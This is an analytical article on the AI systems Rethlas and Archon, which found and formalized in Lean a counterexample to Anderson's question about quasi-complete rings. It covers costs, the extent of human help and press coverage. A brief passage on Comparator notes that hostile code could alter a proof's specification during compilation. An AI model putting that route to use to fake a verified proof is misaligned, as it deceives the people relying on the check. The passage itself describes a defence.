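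Problem 4 concerns polynomials of degree n with real roots λ₁, …, λₙ and leading coefficient 1. For such a polynomial p, let

Φₙ(p) = Σᵢ ( Σ_{j≠i} 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) )²,

which is infinite if p has a repeated root. A formula combines the coefficients of two such polynomials p and q into a third polynomial, p ⊞ₙ q. The question is whether

1/Φₙ(p ⊞ₙ q) ≥ 1/Φₙ(p) + 1/Φₙ(q)

always holds. For p = x² − a² and q = x² − b², the combined polynomial is x² − (a² + b²). Since 1/Φ₂(p) is 2a², both sides equal 2a² + 2b². OpenAI's proof establishes the inequality in every degree.

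Archon formalized both proofs, using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout:

| | Running time | Cost | Mathematical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 4 | about 50 hours | about $1,200 | one hint |
| Problem 6 | about 30 hours | about $750 | none |

One mathematician looked at the progress reports and code about once a day, for roughly twenty minutes. After each run, the team automatically searched the code for loopholes and spent about five minutes reading the main statements and definitions.

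Formalizing later changes to the Problem 6 proof cost much less. Ingo Althöfer found two arguments that improve the constant from 1/256, one to 1/20 and the other to 3/40. Archon formalized both for about $50 in total, reusing most of the existing code, according to frenzymath's *Archon-FirstProof-problem6-augmentation*. For 1/20 it only had to change numerical parameters and the arithmetic that depends on them, while 3/40 also required new lemmas.

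### The hint and the residue theorem

The hint for Problem 4 was for a step about where a polynomial's roots lie. Archon tried to use Rouché's theorem, which counts the roots inside a closed curve by comparing the polynomial with a simpler function. Mathlib did not have this theorem, and Archon made no progress for a long time. The supervisor then wrote, "Use Vieta's formulas." These formulas express a polynomial's coefficients in terms of its roots. For example, if x² + bx + c has roots r and s, then b = −(r + s) and c = rs. Archon rewrote the step as an algebraic calculation and finished it within an hour.

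The hint was short, but it supplied the idea that Archon had missed: this step did not need complex analysis. Elsewhere in Problem 4, Archon made the same kind of change without help. The prose proof used the residue theorem, a result about integrals along closed curves in the complex plane, and Mathlib lacked much of the theory needed to prove it. Archon noticed that the Euler–Jacobi formula was enough. Let f and g be polynomials such that g has no repeated roots and its degree is at least two higher than that of f. According to the formula,

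Σ f(μ)/g′(μ) = 0,

where μ runs over the roots of g.

One can prove this with algebra alone. If g has degree N, then

f(x) = Σ (f(μ)/g′(μ)) · g(x)/(x − μ),

because both sides have degree below N and agree at the N roots of g. The coefficient of xᴺ⁻¹ on the right is the sum in the formula times the leading coefficient of g. On the left it is 0, because the degree of f is at most N − 2.

The step in question is probably the lemma in which OpenAI rewrites Φₙ(p), for a polynomial p without repeated roots. Taking f = (p″)² and g = 4pp′ gives

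Φₙ(p) = −Σ p″(ν)/(4p(ν)),

where ν runs over the roots of p′. For x² − a² the only such root is 0, and the formula gives 1/(2a²), as it should. Ju and colleagues write that the numerator has a higher degree than the denominator, but this must be a slip. The formula requires the opposite, and in OpenAI's lemma the degrees are 2n − 4 and 2n − 1.

When Mathlib lacks a theory or the informal proof has a gap, Archon sometimes postpones the step or reads loosely related material before trying to work around the problem. Telling it to keep working on a particular step helps noticeably.

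### Changes for a larger project

Ju and colleagues found that on harder and longer projects the agents lost track of earlier attempts and returned to the same dead ends. Before working on Anderson's question, the team shortened each round of planning and proving and required every agent to log its work. Shared status files record the project's overall stage, the state of each file, and how the agents removed particular placeholders.

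They also added a Review Agent, which runs at the end of each session and compares the logs of recent sessions. A single failed session may mean only that a lemma is hard, but several that fail at the same obstacle suggest that the plan is wrong. The Review Agent reports such patterns to the Plan Agent, which can then change the strategy, but it does not change the proof itself. Its reports also help people follow the project.

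Ju and colleagues acknowledge that delays which hardly matter in a 50-hour run could add up in a much larger one. But large projects are feasible. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents using a different system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.

As the collection of papers grew, agents also could not always find the passage they needed. The team gave the references a fixed directory structure so that an agent loads only what its current task requires. People supply the main papers at the start, and Archon adds others that it finds. It stores proof ideas from the informal agent separately, so that a language model's suggestion is not mistaken for a published argument. The team also told the Plan Agent to follow the references wherever they seemed reliable. This saved a lot of time otherwise spent on unpromising alternatives, but Ju and colleagues advise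 against making it a rigid rule, because Archon sometimes finds an easier route than the published one.

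## The 80-hour formalization of the counterexample

Archon turned Rethlas's proof into 19,448 lines of Lean in 42 files, running for about 80 hours within a single week. The prose proof is only a few pages long because it quotes theorems from the literature. A finished Lean project needs a proof of every theorem it uses, and Mathlib did not contain the ones that Rethlas had cited. Archon therefore formalized results from six papers, which Ju and colleagues match with the Lean files in an appendix:

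| Paper | What the Lean project contains |
|---|---|
| Anderson, 2014 | A ring is quasi-complete exactly when all its quotients are weakly quasi-complete. A one-dimensional domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when its completion is a domain. |
| Farley, 2016 | A domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when every nonzero prime of its completion contains a nonzero element of the domain. |
| Jensen, 2006; Loepp, 1997; Heitmann, 1993 | A local UFD with completion T and a trivial generic formal fibre exists. |
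| Chevalley, 1943 | Every complete ring is quasi-complete. |

Jensen's construction takes up about 15,000 lines, more than three quarters of the total. Separate groups of files formalize its steps: adding transcendental elements to a ring, closing up its ideals, proving that certain intersections are UFDs, and taking unions. The other roughly 4,400 lines define the two properties, establish the facts about T, prove Anderson's and Farley's results, and put the argument together. Archon stated Jensen's corollary only for the ring T, which is all the counterexample needs.

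### Cost, and a comparison with human experts

The team ran Archon on three Claude Code Max subscriptions, which cost $200 a month each, and used about 70% of each one's weekly quota. Prorated, that usage comes to roughly $100, though buying the subscriptions for this project alone would cost $600.

The two First Proof runs also took 80 hours in total, but the team paid for each call to the model, and the bill was about $1,950. The formalization of Rethlas's proof would probably have cost far more than $100 if billed the same way. AcademicJobs puts the formalization's cost at around $1,400 in API usage, but the paper by Ju and colleagues reports only the subscriptions.

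After interviewing Mathlib contributors, Ju and colleagues estimate that an experienced person writes 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day. At that rate, 19,448 lines would take 78 to 130 working days, or about four to six months. Archon averaged 243 lines per hour of running time.

The comparison is probably too favorable to Archon because it assumes that an expert would have written as many lines. Archon's proofs are long-winded, and an expert would have needed fewer. However, an expert who did not know Jensen's construction would first have had to study it, and the daily rate may not include that time.

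### Two gaps in the description of T

Rethlas identified T with a ring of power series in u and v by replacing x by uv, y by u² and z by v², but did not prove that this substitution turns only multiples of x² − yz into 0.

Archon supplied the proof without consulting any source. It took an arbitrary power series f that the substitution turns into 0 and constructed a series g one coefficient at a time so that f = (x² − yz)g.

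A small case shows how this works. The substitution turns y²z², x²yz and x⁴ into u⁴v⁴, and no other monomial becomes u⁴v⁴. Suppose these three have coefficients r, s and t in f. After the substitution, the coefficient of u⁴v⁴ is r + s + t. This must be 0, so t = −(r + s), and

r·y²z² + s·x²yz + t·x⁴ = (x² − yz)(−r·yz − (r + s)·x²).

In general, the monomials that become the same monomial in u and v form a finite chain, each obtained from the previous one by replacing yz with x². The coefficients of g are the running totals of f's coefficients along the chain, with the sign reversed. The last total is 0 because the substitution turns f into 0, so the division leaves no remainder.

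The shorter argument from even and odd exponents would also have required a Lean proof that every element of T has the form p + xq, where p and q are power series in y and z.

The second gap concerns the claim that T has as many elements as ℂ. Archon recognized that |k|^ℵ₀, the number of power series over an infinite field k, need not equal |k| and that the claim depends on a property of the continuum, the size of ℂ. This size is 2^ℵ₀, so

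(2^ℵ₀)^ℵ₀ = 2^(ℵ₀·ℵ₀) = 2^ℵ₀.

Mathlib already had a lemma for this, which Archon applied.

The equation fails for a field with ℵ_ω elements, the example that refutes the general claim by Jiang and colleagues. Any list of ℵ_ω sequences of elements of such a field can be split into batches of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. Each batch has fewer than ℵ_ω members, so we can choose an element that differs from the n-th term of every sequence in the n-th batch. The sequence with these elements as its n-th terms is not on the list, so there are more sequences than elements of the field.

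Rethlas also did not adequately justify its claim that x and y are linearly independent in Q/MQ, which it needed to show that the prime Q is not principal. Ju and colleagues do not describe how Archon handled this step, but the Lean project includes a full proof that Q is not principal.

### A false start on Jensen's construction

Jensen's construction enlarges a small subring of T in stages, following a well-ordered list of tasks. Positions in the list are ordinals, and a limit ordinal is a position after the first that has no immediate predecessor. The published papers include the instruction to define the rings recursively and take unions at limit ordinals, but not the bookkeeping.

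Archon first tried to avoid the stages by using Zorn's lemma. The lemma applies to a collection in which some members, but not necessarily every pair, can be compared by size or inclusion. If every chain (a subset in which every pair can be compared) has an upper bound in the collection, then some member is maximal, meaning that no other member lies above it. The aim was to take a maximal subring and show that it has all the required properties, since otherwise it could be enlarged.

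Zorn's lemma does not work here, because the counting argument that finds a suitable new element requires the current ring to have fewer elements than ℂ. A long chain of such rings can have a union as large as ℂ, so the chain may have no upper bound among the smaller rings. If the collection includes larger rings, a maximal one may exist but still lack a required element, because the counting argument no longer provides a way to add it. Ju and colleagues similarly explain that the lemma gives existence without control over the intermediate stages.

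Archon also treated "smaller than the continuum" as if it meant "countable". The two are equivalent only under the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than ℂ. The standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it. Without the hypothesis, an intermediate ring in the construction may be uncountable and still smaller than ℂ. A proof that assumed the hypothesis would have shown only that the hypothesis implies a negative answer to Anderson's question.

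The papers contain no warning about either mistake. Archon discovered them later, when it could not prove the limits on size and the rings at limit ordinals lacked properties they were supposed to have. It then worked out the cause without human help and rebuilt the construction over several sessions, changing many interdependent files. A careless use of "countable" could easily have gone unnoticed in a prose proof, but Lean made the failure impossible to overlook.

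The new version defines the ring at each ordinal explicitly from the rings at earlier ordinals. Lean permits this kind of definition, called well-founded recursion, given a proof that one cannot keep moving to earlier ordinals forever. Archon designed a record for each stage that contains the ring, its predecessor, proofs that the ring properly extends its predecessor, a bound on the ring's size, and the closure properties established so far. A separate module proves that unions at limit ordinals are still UFDs and satisfy the size bound, and that prime elements remain prime in them.

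The limit at position α is

max(ℵ₀, number of positions up to and including α).

The explicit bound on each ring's size still holds at limit ordinals because, for infinite κ, the union of at most κ rings with at most κ elements each has at most κ elements. Fewer than |ℂ| positions precede any given one, so every ring in the construction remains smaller than ℂ. Recording only that each ring is smaller than ℂ would be simpler, but that condition might fail at a limit ordinal, since the standard axioms do not rule out that ℂ is a union of fewer than |ℂ| sets, each smaller than ℂ.

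### Kaplansky's criterion instead of Krull domains

To close up an ideal, the construction forms the intersection

B = R[x₁, 1/y₂] ∩ R[x₂, 1/y₁],

where R is a UFD, y₁ and y₂ have no common prime factor in R, and x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ is in R. Heitmann proved that B is a UFD by first showing that it is a Krull domain. A Krull domain is an intersection of discrete valuation rings with the same field of fractions, such that every nonzero element of the field is a unit in all but finitely many of them. The whole numbers are an example. They are the intersection, over all primes p, of the rings of fractions whose denominator is not divisible by p, and a nonzero fraction has only finitely many primes in its numerator and denominator.

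Mathlib had no definition of a Krull domain, so following Heitmann would have meant developing a good deal of theory first. Archon instead used Irving Kaplansky's criterion that a domain is a UFD exactly when every nonzero prime ideal contains a prime element. The criterion was not in any of the papers in the project's reference folder.

One direction of the criterion is immediate, because every nonzero prime ideal of a UFD contains a nonzero non-unit and therefore one of that element's prime factors.

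For the other direction, suppose that every nonzero prime ideal contains a prime element, but that some nonzero element a is neither a unit nor a product of primes. Let S be the set of units and products of a unit with one or more primes. Any divisor of an element of S is also in S, so no multiple of a is in S. Among the ideals that contain a and have no element in S, choose a maximal one. Such an ideal is prime. It is nonzero, so by assumption it contains a prime element, but every prime element is in S. This is a contradiction, so every nonzero element is a unit or a product of primes, and factorizations into primes are unique.

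The criterion reduces the problem to finding a prime element in each nonzero prime ideal P of B. The first candidates are the prime factors of y₁ and y₂ in R, which remain prime in B. Let p be a prime factor of y₁. It is still prime in R[x₁, 1/y₂], because p does not divide y₂, and it is a unit in R[x₂, 1/y₁]. If p divides a product bc in B, then it divides b or c in the first ring, say b. The quotient b/p is also in the second ring, where p is a unit, so b/p is in B. The same argument with the two rings exchanged works for prime factors of y₂.

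If P contains one of these primes, there is nothing left to show. Otherwise, inverting y₁y₂ turns B into the UFD R[x₁, 1/(y₁y₂)], where P generates a nonzero prime ideal, which therefore contains a prime element. Multiplying that element by a suitable power of y₁y₂ gives an element of P. Dividing out the prime factors of y₁ and y₂ as often as possible then gives an element q. This takes only finitely many divisions because each factor is prime in one of the two UFDs that contain B, and q is still in P because none of the removed factors are in P.

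To see that q is prime in B, suppose that q divides bc. After inverting y₁y₂, q divides b or c, say b, so (y₁y₂)ⁿb = qd for some n ≥ 0 and some d in B. No prime factor of y₁y₂ divides q, so they all divide d and we can cancel them. So q divides b in B itself, and B is a UFD by the criterion.

Ju and colleagues describe Archon's route as more concise than Heitmann's. It avoids the theory needed for the Krull version, though nobody completed that version in Lean for comparison. Kaplansky's criterion is a standard textbook theorem that very likely appeared in the language model's training data. Archon's contribution was finding that this theorem would work with what Mathlib already had.

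### A run with human help and a run without

Ju and colleagues also tested whether mathematical advice would speed Archon up. They saved the project when three placeholders remained, all connected with the proof that intersections like B are UFDs, and started two runs from that checkpoint. In one, a human supervisor gave Archon a written blueprint for the proof to use as a reference. The other continued without help.

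| | Time to finish | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| With the blueprint | 2 hours 12 minutes | 1 |
| Without the blueprint | 3 hours 43 minutes | 2 |

The run without help took about 70% longer. But there was only one run of each kind, and a language model's time on the same task can vary widely, so some or all of the difference could be chance. The times also exclude writing the blueprint, which has seven steps and a supporting lemma. If that took more than an hour and a half, the help took more time than it saved.

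Archon kept using Kaplansky's criterion instead of switching to the blueprint's recommended route through Krull domains. It borrowed only the observations and lemmas that were useful for both approaches. These probably included the facts that prime factors of y₁ and y₂ remain prime in B and that inverting them gives a UFD, since the blueprint contains proofs of both and the Kaplansky argument depends on them.

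Archon may have been right to keep to its own route. The blueprint suggests defining a Krull domain in Lean as a domain that is the intersection of all valuation rings between it and its field of fractions. That definition omits the finiteness condition and describes a larger class, the integrally closed domains. In some of these, a nonzero element is divisible by every power of a prime p. The blueprint's proof has to rule this out when it divides out the prime factors of y₁ and y₂, so the suggested definition would have been too weak for the proof. The prose part of the blueprint does use the finiteness condition correctly.

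The experiment concerned one lemma and came late in the project, when Archon had already found a workable approach. Earlier advice might have mattered much more. For example, someone who knew the construction could have warned Archon about Zorn's lemma before Archon built anything on it.

### What the final check covers

The finished project compiles without errors, and the team ran Comparator to confirm that it proves the theorem in the 30-line specification.

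The first definition in the specification says that a local ring R is quasi-complete if, for every sequence of ideals A in which each ideal contains the next, and for every natural number k, there is an s such that

`A s ≤ (⨅ n, A n) ⊔ (IsLocalRing.maximalIdeal R) ^ k`

For ideals, `≤` means "is contained in", `⨅` is the intersection and `⊔` is the sum. So the line means that the ideal with index s is contained in the sum of two ideals, the intersection of all the ideals in the sequence and the k-th power of the maximal ideal. The second definition adds the condition that the intersection is zero and omits the intersection from the conclusion. The theorem is that some commutative ring is local, Noetherian and weakly quasi-complete but not quasi-complete.

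A reader has to judge whether the Lean statement matches Anderson's question. The Lean definitions differ from his in two small, harmless ways. They allow k to be 0, because natural numbers in Lean start at 0, but the zeroth power of m is the whole ring, so the condition holds automatically. They also apply to local rings that are not Noetherian, but the theorem requires R to be Noetherian.

The rest of the project offers some evidence that the definitions are right. Archon used the same two definitions to prove that complete rings are quasi-complete, that quasi-complete rings are weakly quasi-complete, and that a ring is quasi-complete exactly when all its quotients are weakly quasi-complete. A mistake in either definition would probably have made at least one of these known results fail. The first result is Chevalley's theorem, which is useful here as a check even though the counterexample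 does not depend on it.

Comparator also compares every definition that the theorem's statement depends on. Without this step, someone could define `IsQuasiComplete` differently and prove an easier theorem under the same name.

The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* lists the conditions under which the result is guaranteed. The kernel must be correct, the sandbox that isolates the project's code must work, and the specification and everything it imports must be trustworthy. The user must also not have compiled the project beforehand, since hostile code could have altered the specification during compilation. Users who worry about the kernel can have Comparator run a second one, nanoda, so a false proof would have to pass both.

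Archon had compiled its own code many times during the project. Anyone who wants the full guarantee can download the public code to a clean computer, compare the specification with the printed version and run Comparator there. Comparator was first developed for a series of mathematics competitions for AI, and Lean now uses it to check entries on its leaderboard for AI formalization.

Comparator verifies only the theorem in the specification. It does not check that the Lean version of Jensen's construction agrees with Jensen's paper, or that a lemma named after Farley states what Farley proved. This doesn't matter for Anderson's question, because any valid proof of the final theorem is enough. Anyone reusing one of the lemmas would have to read its statement, and the definitions behind it, as carefully as the 30 lines.

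### Delays and code that is hard to reuse

The code would also be hard to reuse because it has long step-by-step proofs, narrow lemmas and unconventional names, as Archon's output usually does. When Archon splits off a lemma, it usually copies the exact claim it needs at that point and simplifies it a little, so the lemma may hold only for one ring at one stage of the construction.

This matters most for the 15,000 lines on Jensen's construction. Algebraists have used the same method to build many other rings, so a general version in Mathlib would be widely useful, but the present code is not general. An estimate of the labour that Archon saved should therefore count the project as a correct proof of one theorem. An expert would normally produce more than that in several months of work.

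Archon also lost time because it tended to put off hard steps, although it eventually finished them all. Ju and colleagues found that the best remedy was to have an expert decide, case by case, whether Archon should persist with the published argument or look for another. If Archon had been told always to follow the papers, it could not have used Kaplansky's criterion.

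## What people did and what the system did

Ju and colleagues write that they resolved Anderson's question "automatically" and verified the proof in Lean with "essentially no human intervention". During the formalization, Archon could not download papers behind a paywall, so people fetched them. They call this "the only human intervention". The operator did not need to make any mathematical judgments.

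The specific statement covers only Archon's 80 hours, not the choice of question, the wording of the prompt Rethlas received, or the checks people made afterwards.

### Choosing the question

People chose Problem 8a from a published list, so Rethlas began with a well-posed question that experts considered worth answering.

The team also gave Rethlas other problems from the same list. Jiang and colleagues include one of them, Problem 4a(ii), on whether a certain finiteness property of a ring carries over to larger rings built from it and a group. A team with a long list can try many problems and publish only the successes, so it helps to know how many attempts failed. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its agent Aletheia went through 700 open problems from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures and solved four autonomously. Ju and colleagues give no comparable count in their account of Anderson's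 question, so one cannot tell how often Rethlas would solve a problem chosen at random from the list. The missing count does not affect how independently Rethlas worked on Anderson's question.

### A prompt that contained the answer

Anderson asked whether every weakly quasi-complete ring is quasi-complete. Ju and colleagues write that they "tasked Rethlas with exploring both possibilities", but the recorded prompt ends with the instruction "Prove that there exists a weakly quasi-complete ring that is not quasi-complete." The published output preserves this wording because blueprints repeat the problem word for word.

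In this run, Rethlas did not have to decide whether the two properties coincide. Consistent with the prompt, Ju and colleagues say that the search started from "the initial problem stated in Theorem 1", which asserts that a counterexample exists. All four of Rethlas's plans aim at a counterexample. The paper reproduces no output from a run that tried to prove that the properties coincide.

There are innocent explanations. The team may have started two runs, one for each answer, and published the one that succeeded. In that case nobody had to guess the answer, and the statement about both possibilities is accurate, but the reported 45 minutes exclude the time spent on the unsuccessful run. Or Rethlas may have explored the open question first and leaned towards a counterexample, after which someone reworded the prompt. The system would then have chosen the direction itself, but the search would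 have taken longer than reported. Or a mathematician on the team may have expected a counterexample and written the prompt accordingly. In that case a person would have made an important mathematical judgment.

Having the direction saved little computing time. Running both directions side by side, and stopping when either run produced an accepted proof, would have used about 90 minutes instead of 45. If the run in the wrong direction had produced a false proof that the verification agent accepted, Lean would have exposed the mistake, though perhaps only after Archon had spent days on it.

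Being told which answer to prove may matter more for the search itself. Someone who doesn't know the answer has to divide their effort between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample, and each failed construction looks like evidence that no counterexample exists. An agent told to prove that one exists can respond to a failed construction by trying another. Rethlas abandoned plans A and C and went on to plan D, as one would hope from an agent with no reason to doubt its goal.

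The team later showed that Rethlas can work without this help. For the question about algebraic groups, the prompt asked for either a proof or a counterexample, and Rethlas said at the start of its answer that it would prove the statement and that "there is no counterexample". But that run used the newer GPT-5.5, so it does not show what Rethlas would have done with an open prompt and GPT-5.4.

### Two results that the prompt supplied

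The rest of the prompt is a paragraph of definitions and known facts. It cites Chevalley's 1943 paper as number 24, but the paper has a different number in the bibliography of Ju and colleagues. The team probably copied the paragraph from the list of open problems and replaced the question at the end with an instruction.

Two of the facts the proof depends on are results by Anderson. The table shows the source of each main part of the proof.

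| Part of the proof | Origin |
|---|---|
| The answer is no. | The prompt |
| A ring is quasi-complete exactly when all its quotients are weakly quasi-complete. | The prompt |
| A one-dimensional domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when its completion is a domain. | The prompt |
| A domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when every nonzero prime of its completion contains a nonzero element of the domain. | Farley's paper, which Rethlas found |
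| A local UFD with a chosen completion and a trivial generic formal fibre exists. | Jensen's paper, which Rethlas found |
| T is a suitable completion, and its prime Q leads to a bad quotient. | Rethlas |

The two supplied results helped substantially by showing what kind of ring to look for. Finding one also required Jensen's corollary and a choice of T, neither of which the prompt mentions.

Leaving the two results out of the prompt would probably have made little difference. Both are published, and in its first round of searching Rethlas found the problem list from which the prompt's paragraph probably comes. Any mathematician who took up the question would have read both results at the start. GPT-5.4 Pro was also given at least one of them, since its separate answer refers to "the criterion you quoted" when it uses the result on quotients.

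However, Rethlas cited the problem statement for both results instead of proving them. If someone had misquoted Anderson in the prompt, the error could have ended up in the proof. Archon later proved both results in Lean, so the final theorem doesn't depend on the accuracy of the prompt.

### The paywalled papers

During the formalization, people downloaded the papers that Archon could not retrieve and put them in the project's reference folder. Archon then converted the scanned pages to text and organized them. The folder contains one file for each of the six papers that the Lean project draws on. Ju and colleagues do not specify which were behind a paywall.

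Fetching a named paper requires a library subscription but no mathematics. Choosing which papers to fetch also required little mathematics in this case. Rethlas's output names four of the six, those by Anderson, Farley, Jensen and Chevalley. The other two, by Heitmann and Loepp, contain the construction that Jensen's proof builds on.

People have a larger role in the general description of Archon, where human experts prepare the references when a project begins. The two descriptions are compatible if that preparation consisted of the downloads for this project, or if Ju and colleagues count work done before the start as setup rather than intervention. In the second case, "the only human intervention" excludes that earlier work.

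The team's instructions to Archon raise a similar problem. A standing instruction that the Plan Agent should follow the literature is part of the setup, but an instruction to keep working on a certain lemma requires someone to look at the state of the proof and judge that the lemma is within reach. Ju and colleagues recommend such case-by-case advice but don't say in which projects they gave it. If they gave any during the main run on Anderson's question, their statement about the downloads would be wrong.

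In support of their account, the Peking University team say in a revised version of the paper that the hint about Vieta's formulas in First Proof was the only time in their projects that human mathematical input changed Archon's strategy. They also say that the main experiment did not use the blueprint from their test of human help, and the unaided run in that test also finished.

### Checking and rewriting afterwards

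After Lean accepted the proof, people still had to confirm that the 30-line specification expresses Anderson's question. This takes some mathematical judgment, though not much. In their conclusion, Ju and colleagues describe it as the main task left to people and estimate that a project like this needs one or two people with a mathematical background, who need almost no experience of formalization. The same check would be necessary if a human expert had written all 19,448 lines, so it is not evidence that Archon needed help.

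People also rewrote Rethlas's proof to make it easier to read. If Archon had received the rewritten version, this would count as human help between the two runs. The names in the Lean code suggest that Archon worked from the original. Rethlas labelled its second lemma `jensen_special_case`, and the corresponding Lean theorem has the same name, which does not appear in the text of the edited version. The label of the first lemma, `complete_domain_choice`, resembles the name of the Lean folder `CompleteDomain`. This evidence is not conclusive, since the editors could have kept the labels in their source file, but it fits the account that Archon received the proof unedited.

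### What people built beforehand

The team wrote the skills for Rethlas, based Archon's skills on an existing collection for Lean 4, and built both search engines. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the language models, and volunteers had written the parts of Mathlib that the proof depends on.

People's earlier work on the systems counts as mathematical help to the extent that it is specific to this problem. Rethlas's seven skills are general problem-solving methods, and none concerns commutative algebra. Matlas is equally general. Archon's skills and prompts are less clear-cut because users can adapt them to each project. An instruction such as "do not use Zorn's lemma for the construction" would be mathematical help, even if someone wrote it before the run began. Archon mistakenly tried to use Zorn's lemma, which suggests that it had no such instruction.

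Whether the system worked autonomously depends only on whether people took part in solving this problem. The preparation matters for judging how much of the success is due to the Peking University team's design and how much to the models.

### Scales of autonomy

In 2026, several groups published scales for rating AI's role in research. Google DeepMind's fits this case best because it is designed for mathematics and rates a result's significance separately from the AI's contribution. For the AI's contribution, it classes a result as primarily human, a collaboration between people and AI, or essentially autonomous.

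Rethlas and Archon's result belongs in the essentially autonomous class. People contributed the question, its direction and two published theorems, while the system found the idea, wrote the proof and formalized it. The two lowest levels on the significance scale are negligible novelty and minor novelty. The result ranks above the lowest level because the question had been open for twelve years, but far below the top because the proof is a short combination of known theorems.

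Google's use of the word "autonomous" supports this classification. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says that Aletheia "completely autonomously" produced the mathematics of a paper on eigenweights, which are constants associated with certain groups of matrices. The same text reports that the research team had told Aletheia to calculate the eigenweights for all classical groups. If Aletheia's work was completely autonomous even though people set the task, then setting the task doesn't rule out autonomy in the case of Anderson's question either. But the prompt for Anderson's question revealed the answer, which an instruction to calculate a constant does not do.

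Other scales differ mainly in what they expect of people at the highest level:

- In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, the highest of the levels still has a researcher who brings the question and outlines a plan, including promising directions and approaches that have failed. Rethlas received less than this, since its prompt contains no plan. The researcher in the guide also checks correctness, confirms originality and decides what to publish. Lean took over most of the first task for Anderson's question, and people did the other two.
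- *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open language model for mathematics, reserves its fifth and highest level for systems that choose their own research objectives. Systems at the fourth level plan and carry out work independently within objectives that people have set. Rethlas and Archon both fit the fourth level.
- *AutoResearch AI* (2026) considers separately who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who has the authority to validate the results. The last of these is unusual in this case. Lean's kernel, which is neither a person nor a language model, decided whether the proof was valid, and people decided whether the theorem was the right one.

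*ZGCM-1* rates AI's part in its own project at the fourth level for running experiments but only the second for designing model architectures, and concludes that grading each task is better than giving the whole project a single level. Separate grades also suit this case. People chose the question and checked its formal statement, so the AI had no autonomy in those tasks. It had almost complete autonomy in the formalization and a great deal in the search for a proof, though with some doubt about the direction of that search.

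One of the notions of autonomous discovery in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) is much stricter. It requires an AI to make discoveries that the AI itself finds interesting and important. Rethlas does not meet this standard because the system worked on a question that interested Anderson. Many human doctoral students do not meet it either, because their advisers choose their first problem, so the standard is a poor test of who solved a given problem.

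### Is the authors' wording fair?

One defence of the wording is that every mathematician relies on teachers, libraries and questions that others have asked. If these count as intervention, nobody has ever solved a problem alone. Beyond these, people contributed little. The prompt is nearly a copy of a published paragraph, and the downloads replaced a library login. Nobody suggested Jensen's paper or the ring T to Rethlas, repaired the proof before Archon formalized it, or told Archon to abandon Zorn's lemma. These were the steps that required mathematical ideas. As for the direction, a team with no idea of the answer could have written both prompts in a few minutes.

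Critics can reply that Anderson asked whether the weak property implies the strong one, and the only recorded prompt already contains the answer. A reader who sees that an AI "automatically" resolved an open question will assume that it found the correct answer itself. Ju and colleagues say that the system considered both answers, but they have published nothing from its work on the opposite answer. Their account of what people did during the runs also comes entirely from the team. Lean can verify that the proof is correct, but not that nobody helped produce it. Outsiders could check the account if they had complete logs of both systems, including every message from a person.

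The wording is fair for the formalization, unless the team gave unreported advice during the run. It is too broad for the search. A more accurate account is that people asked Rethlas to prove that a counterexample exists and pointed it to two known theorems, and Rethlas then found the proof without further mathematical help.

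## How the press reported the result from April 2026

Ju and colleagues posted their paper on 4 April 2026. The English-language press began covering it about eight days later, mostly reporting that a Chinese AI had solved an old problem by itself. Many reports left out the answer to Anderson's question, and several attributed the 80 hours to the wrong part of the work.

### How the story spread

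The earliest trace of a news report is GDELT Cloud's *Chinese AI solves decade-old math problem without human help* (2026), an entry dated 12 April in a database that groups articles by event. The entry is based on a single article, probably from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that the Indian broadcaster NDTV names as its source. The Bangkok Post published *Chinese AI solves decade-old maths problem in hours, with no human intervention* (2026) on the morning of 13 April. All three texts describe a link between natural-language reasoning and "formal machine verification", and the shared wording suggests that they come from the same report.

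The Independent, a British news outlet, ran the story under at least three headlines on 13 April. *Chinese AI cracks decade-old math problem without human oversight* (2026) appeared on the news aggregator Newswav at 7:44 in the evening, Malaysian time. *AI in China cracks decade-old algebra problem without human intervention* (2026), a bullet-point summary, followed an hour later, and *Chinese AI cracks decade-old maths problem without human input* (2026) appeared shortly before eleven. Peking University then posted the last version on its English-language news site under the same headline, also dated 13 April.

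Other outlets drew on these reports. TechRadar's *'Essentially no human intervention'* credits The Independent. Gupta's *AI model solves over 10-year-old maths problem in 80 hours* (2026), published on 14 April, condenses an article from the Indian site Moneycontrol into three sentences. ScienceBlogs' *KI findet Gegenbeispiel zu einer mathematischen Vermutung* (2026) ("AI finds counterexample to a mathematical conjecture"), published the same day on a German mathematics blog, draws on the paper itself and quotes from its abstract.

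Jo24's Arabic-language report from Jordan, *ثورة في عالم الرياضيات* (2026) ("A revolution in the world of mathematics"), is dated 1 July. But the file name of its picture contains a time stamp from 14 April, so the article is probably from the spring, and the page may show the date someone opened it.

The Spanish outlet Vozpópuli followed on 21 April with a longer, detailed analysis in English, *Chinese AI is no longer just answering prompts* (2026). A month later, Castelvecchi (2026) mentioned the result in one sentence of *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, a feature in the journal Nature about the whole field. Chinese-language coverage that year included two interviews with Dong, one of them in China Science Daily.

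### A "solved" conjecture with no answer

Anderson had asked a question, and the answer is no. The Independent reported that the system had solved "Anderson's algebra conjecture" but did not explain what the conjecture was or whether it was true. TechRadar did not explain this either, and its headline ends with "and even proves it", which most readers will take to mean that the conjecture was true.

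The paper made it easy for someone who read only parts of it to think that the AI had proved a conjecture. Its abstract, introduction and conclusion all say that the system resolved or solved an open problem, but they don't give the solution. The negative answer first appears in the fourth of six sections. Most outlets quoted a sentence from the conclusion about solving the problem "with essentially no human intervention". Reporters also quoted from the fifth section, on the formalization, which begins by referring to "the complete proof of Anderson's conjecture". An appendix has the heading "Mathematical Proof of Anderson's Conjecture".

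The team kept the label "Anderson's conjecture" in its follow-up paper in May. Jiang and colleagues print it above a version of Problem 8a that ends with the instruction to prove that a counterexample exists. Anderson did not predict a counterexample, but a reader could conclude from this wording that he did, and that the AI had therefore proved his conjecture.

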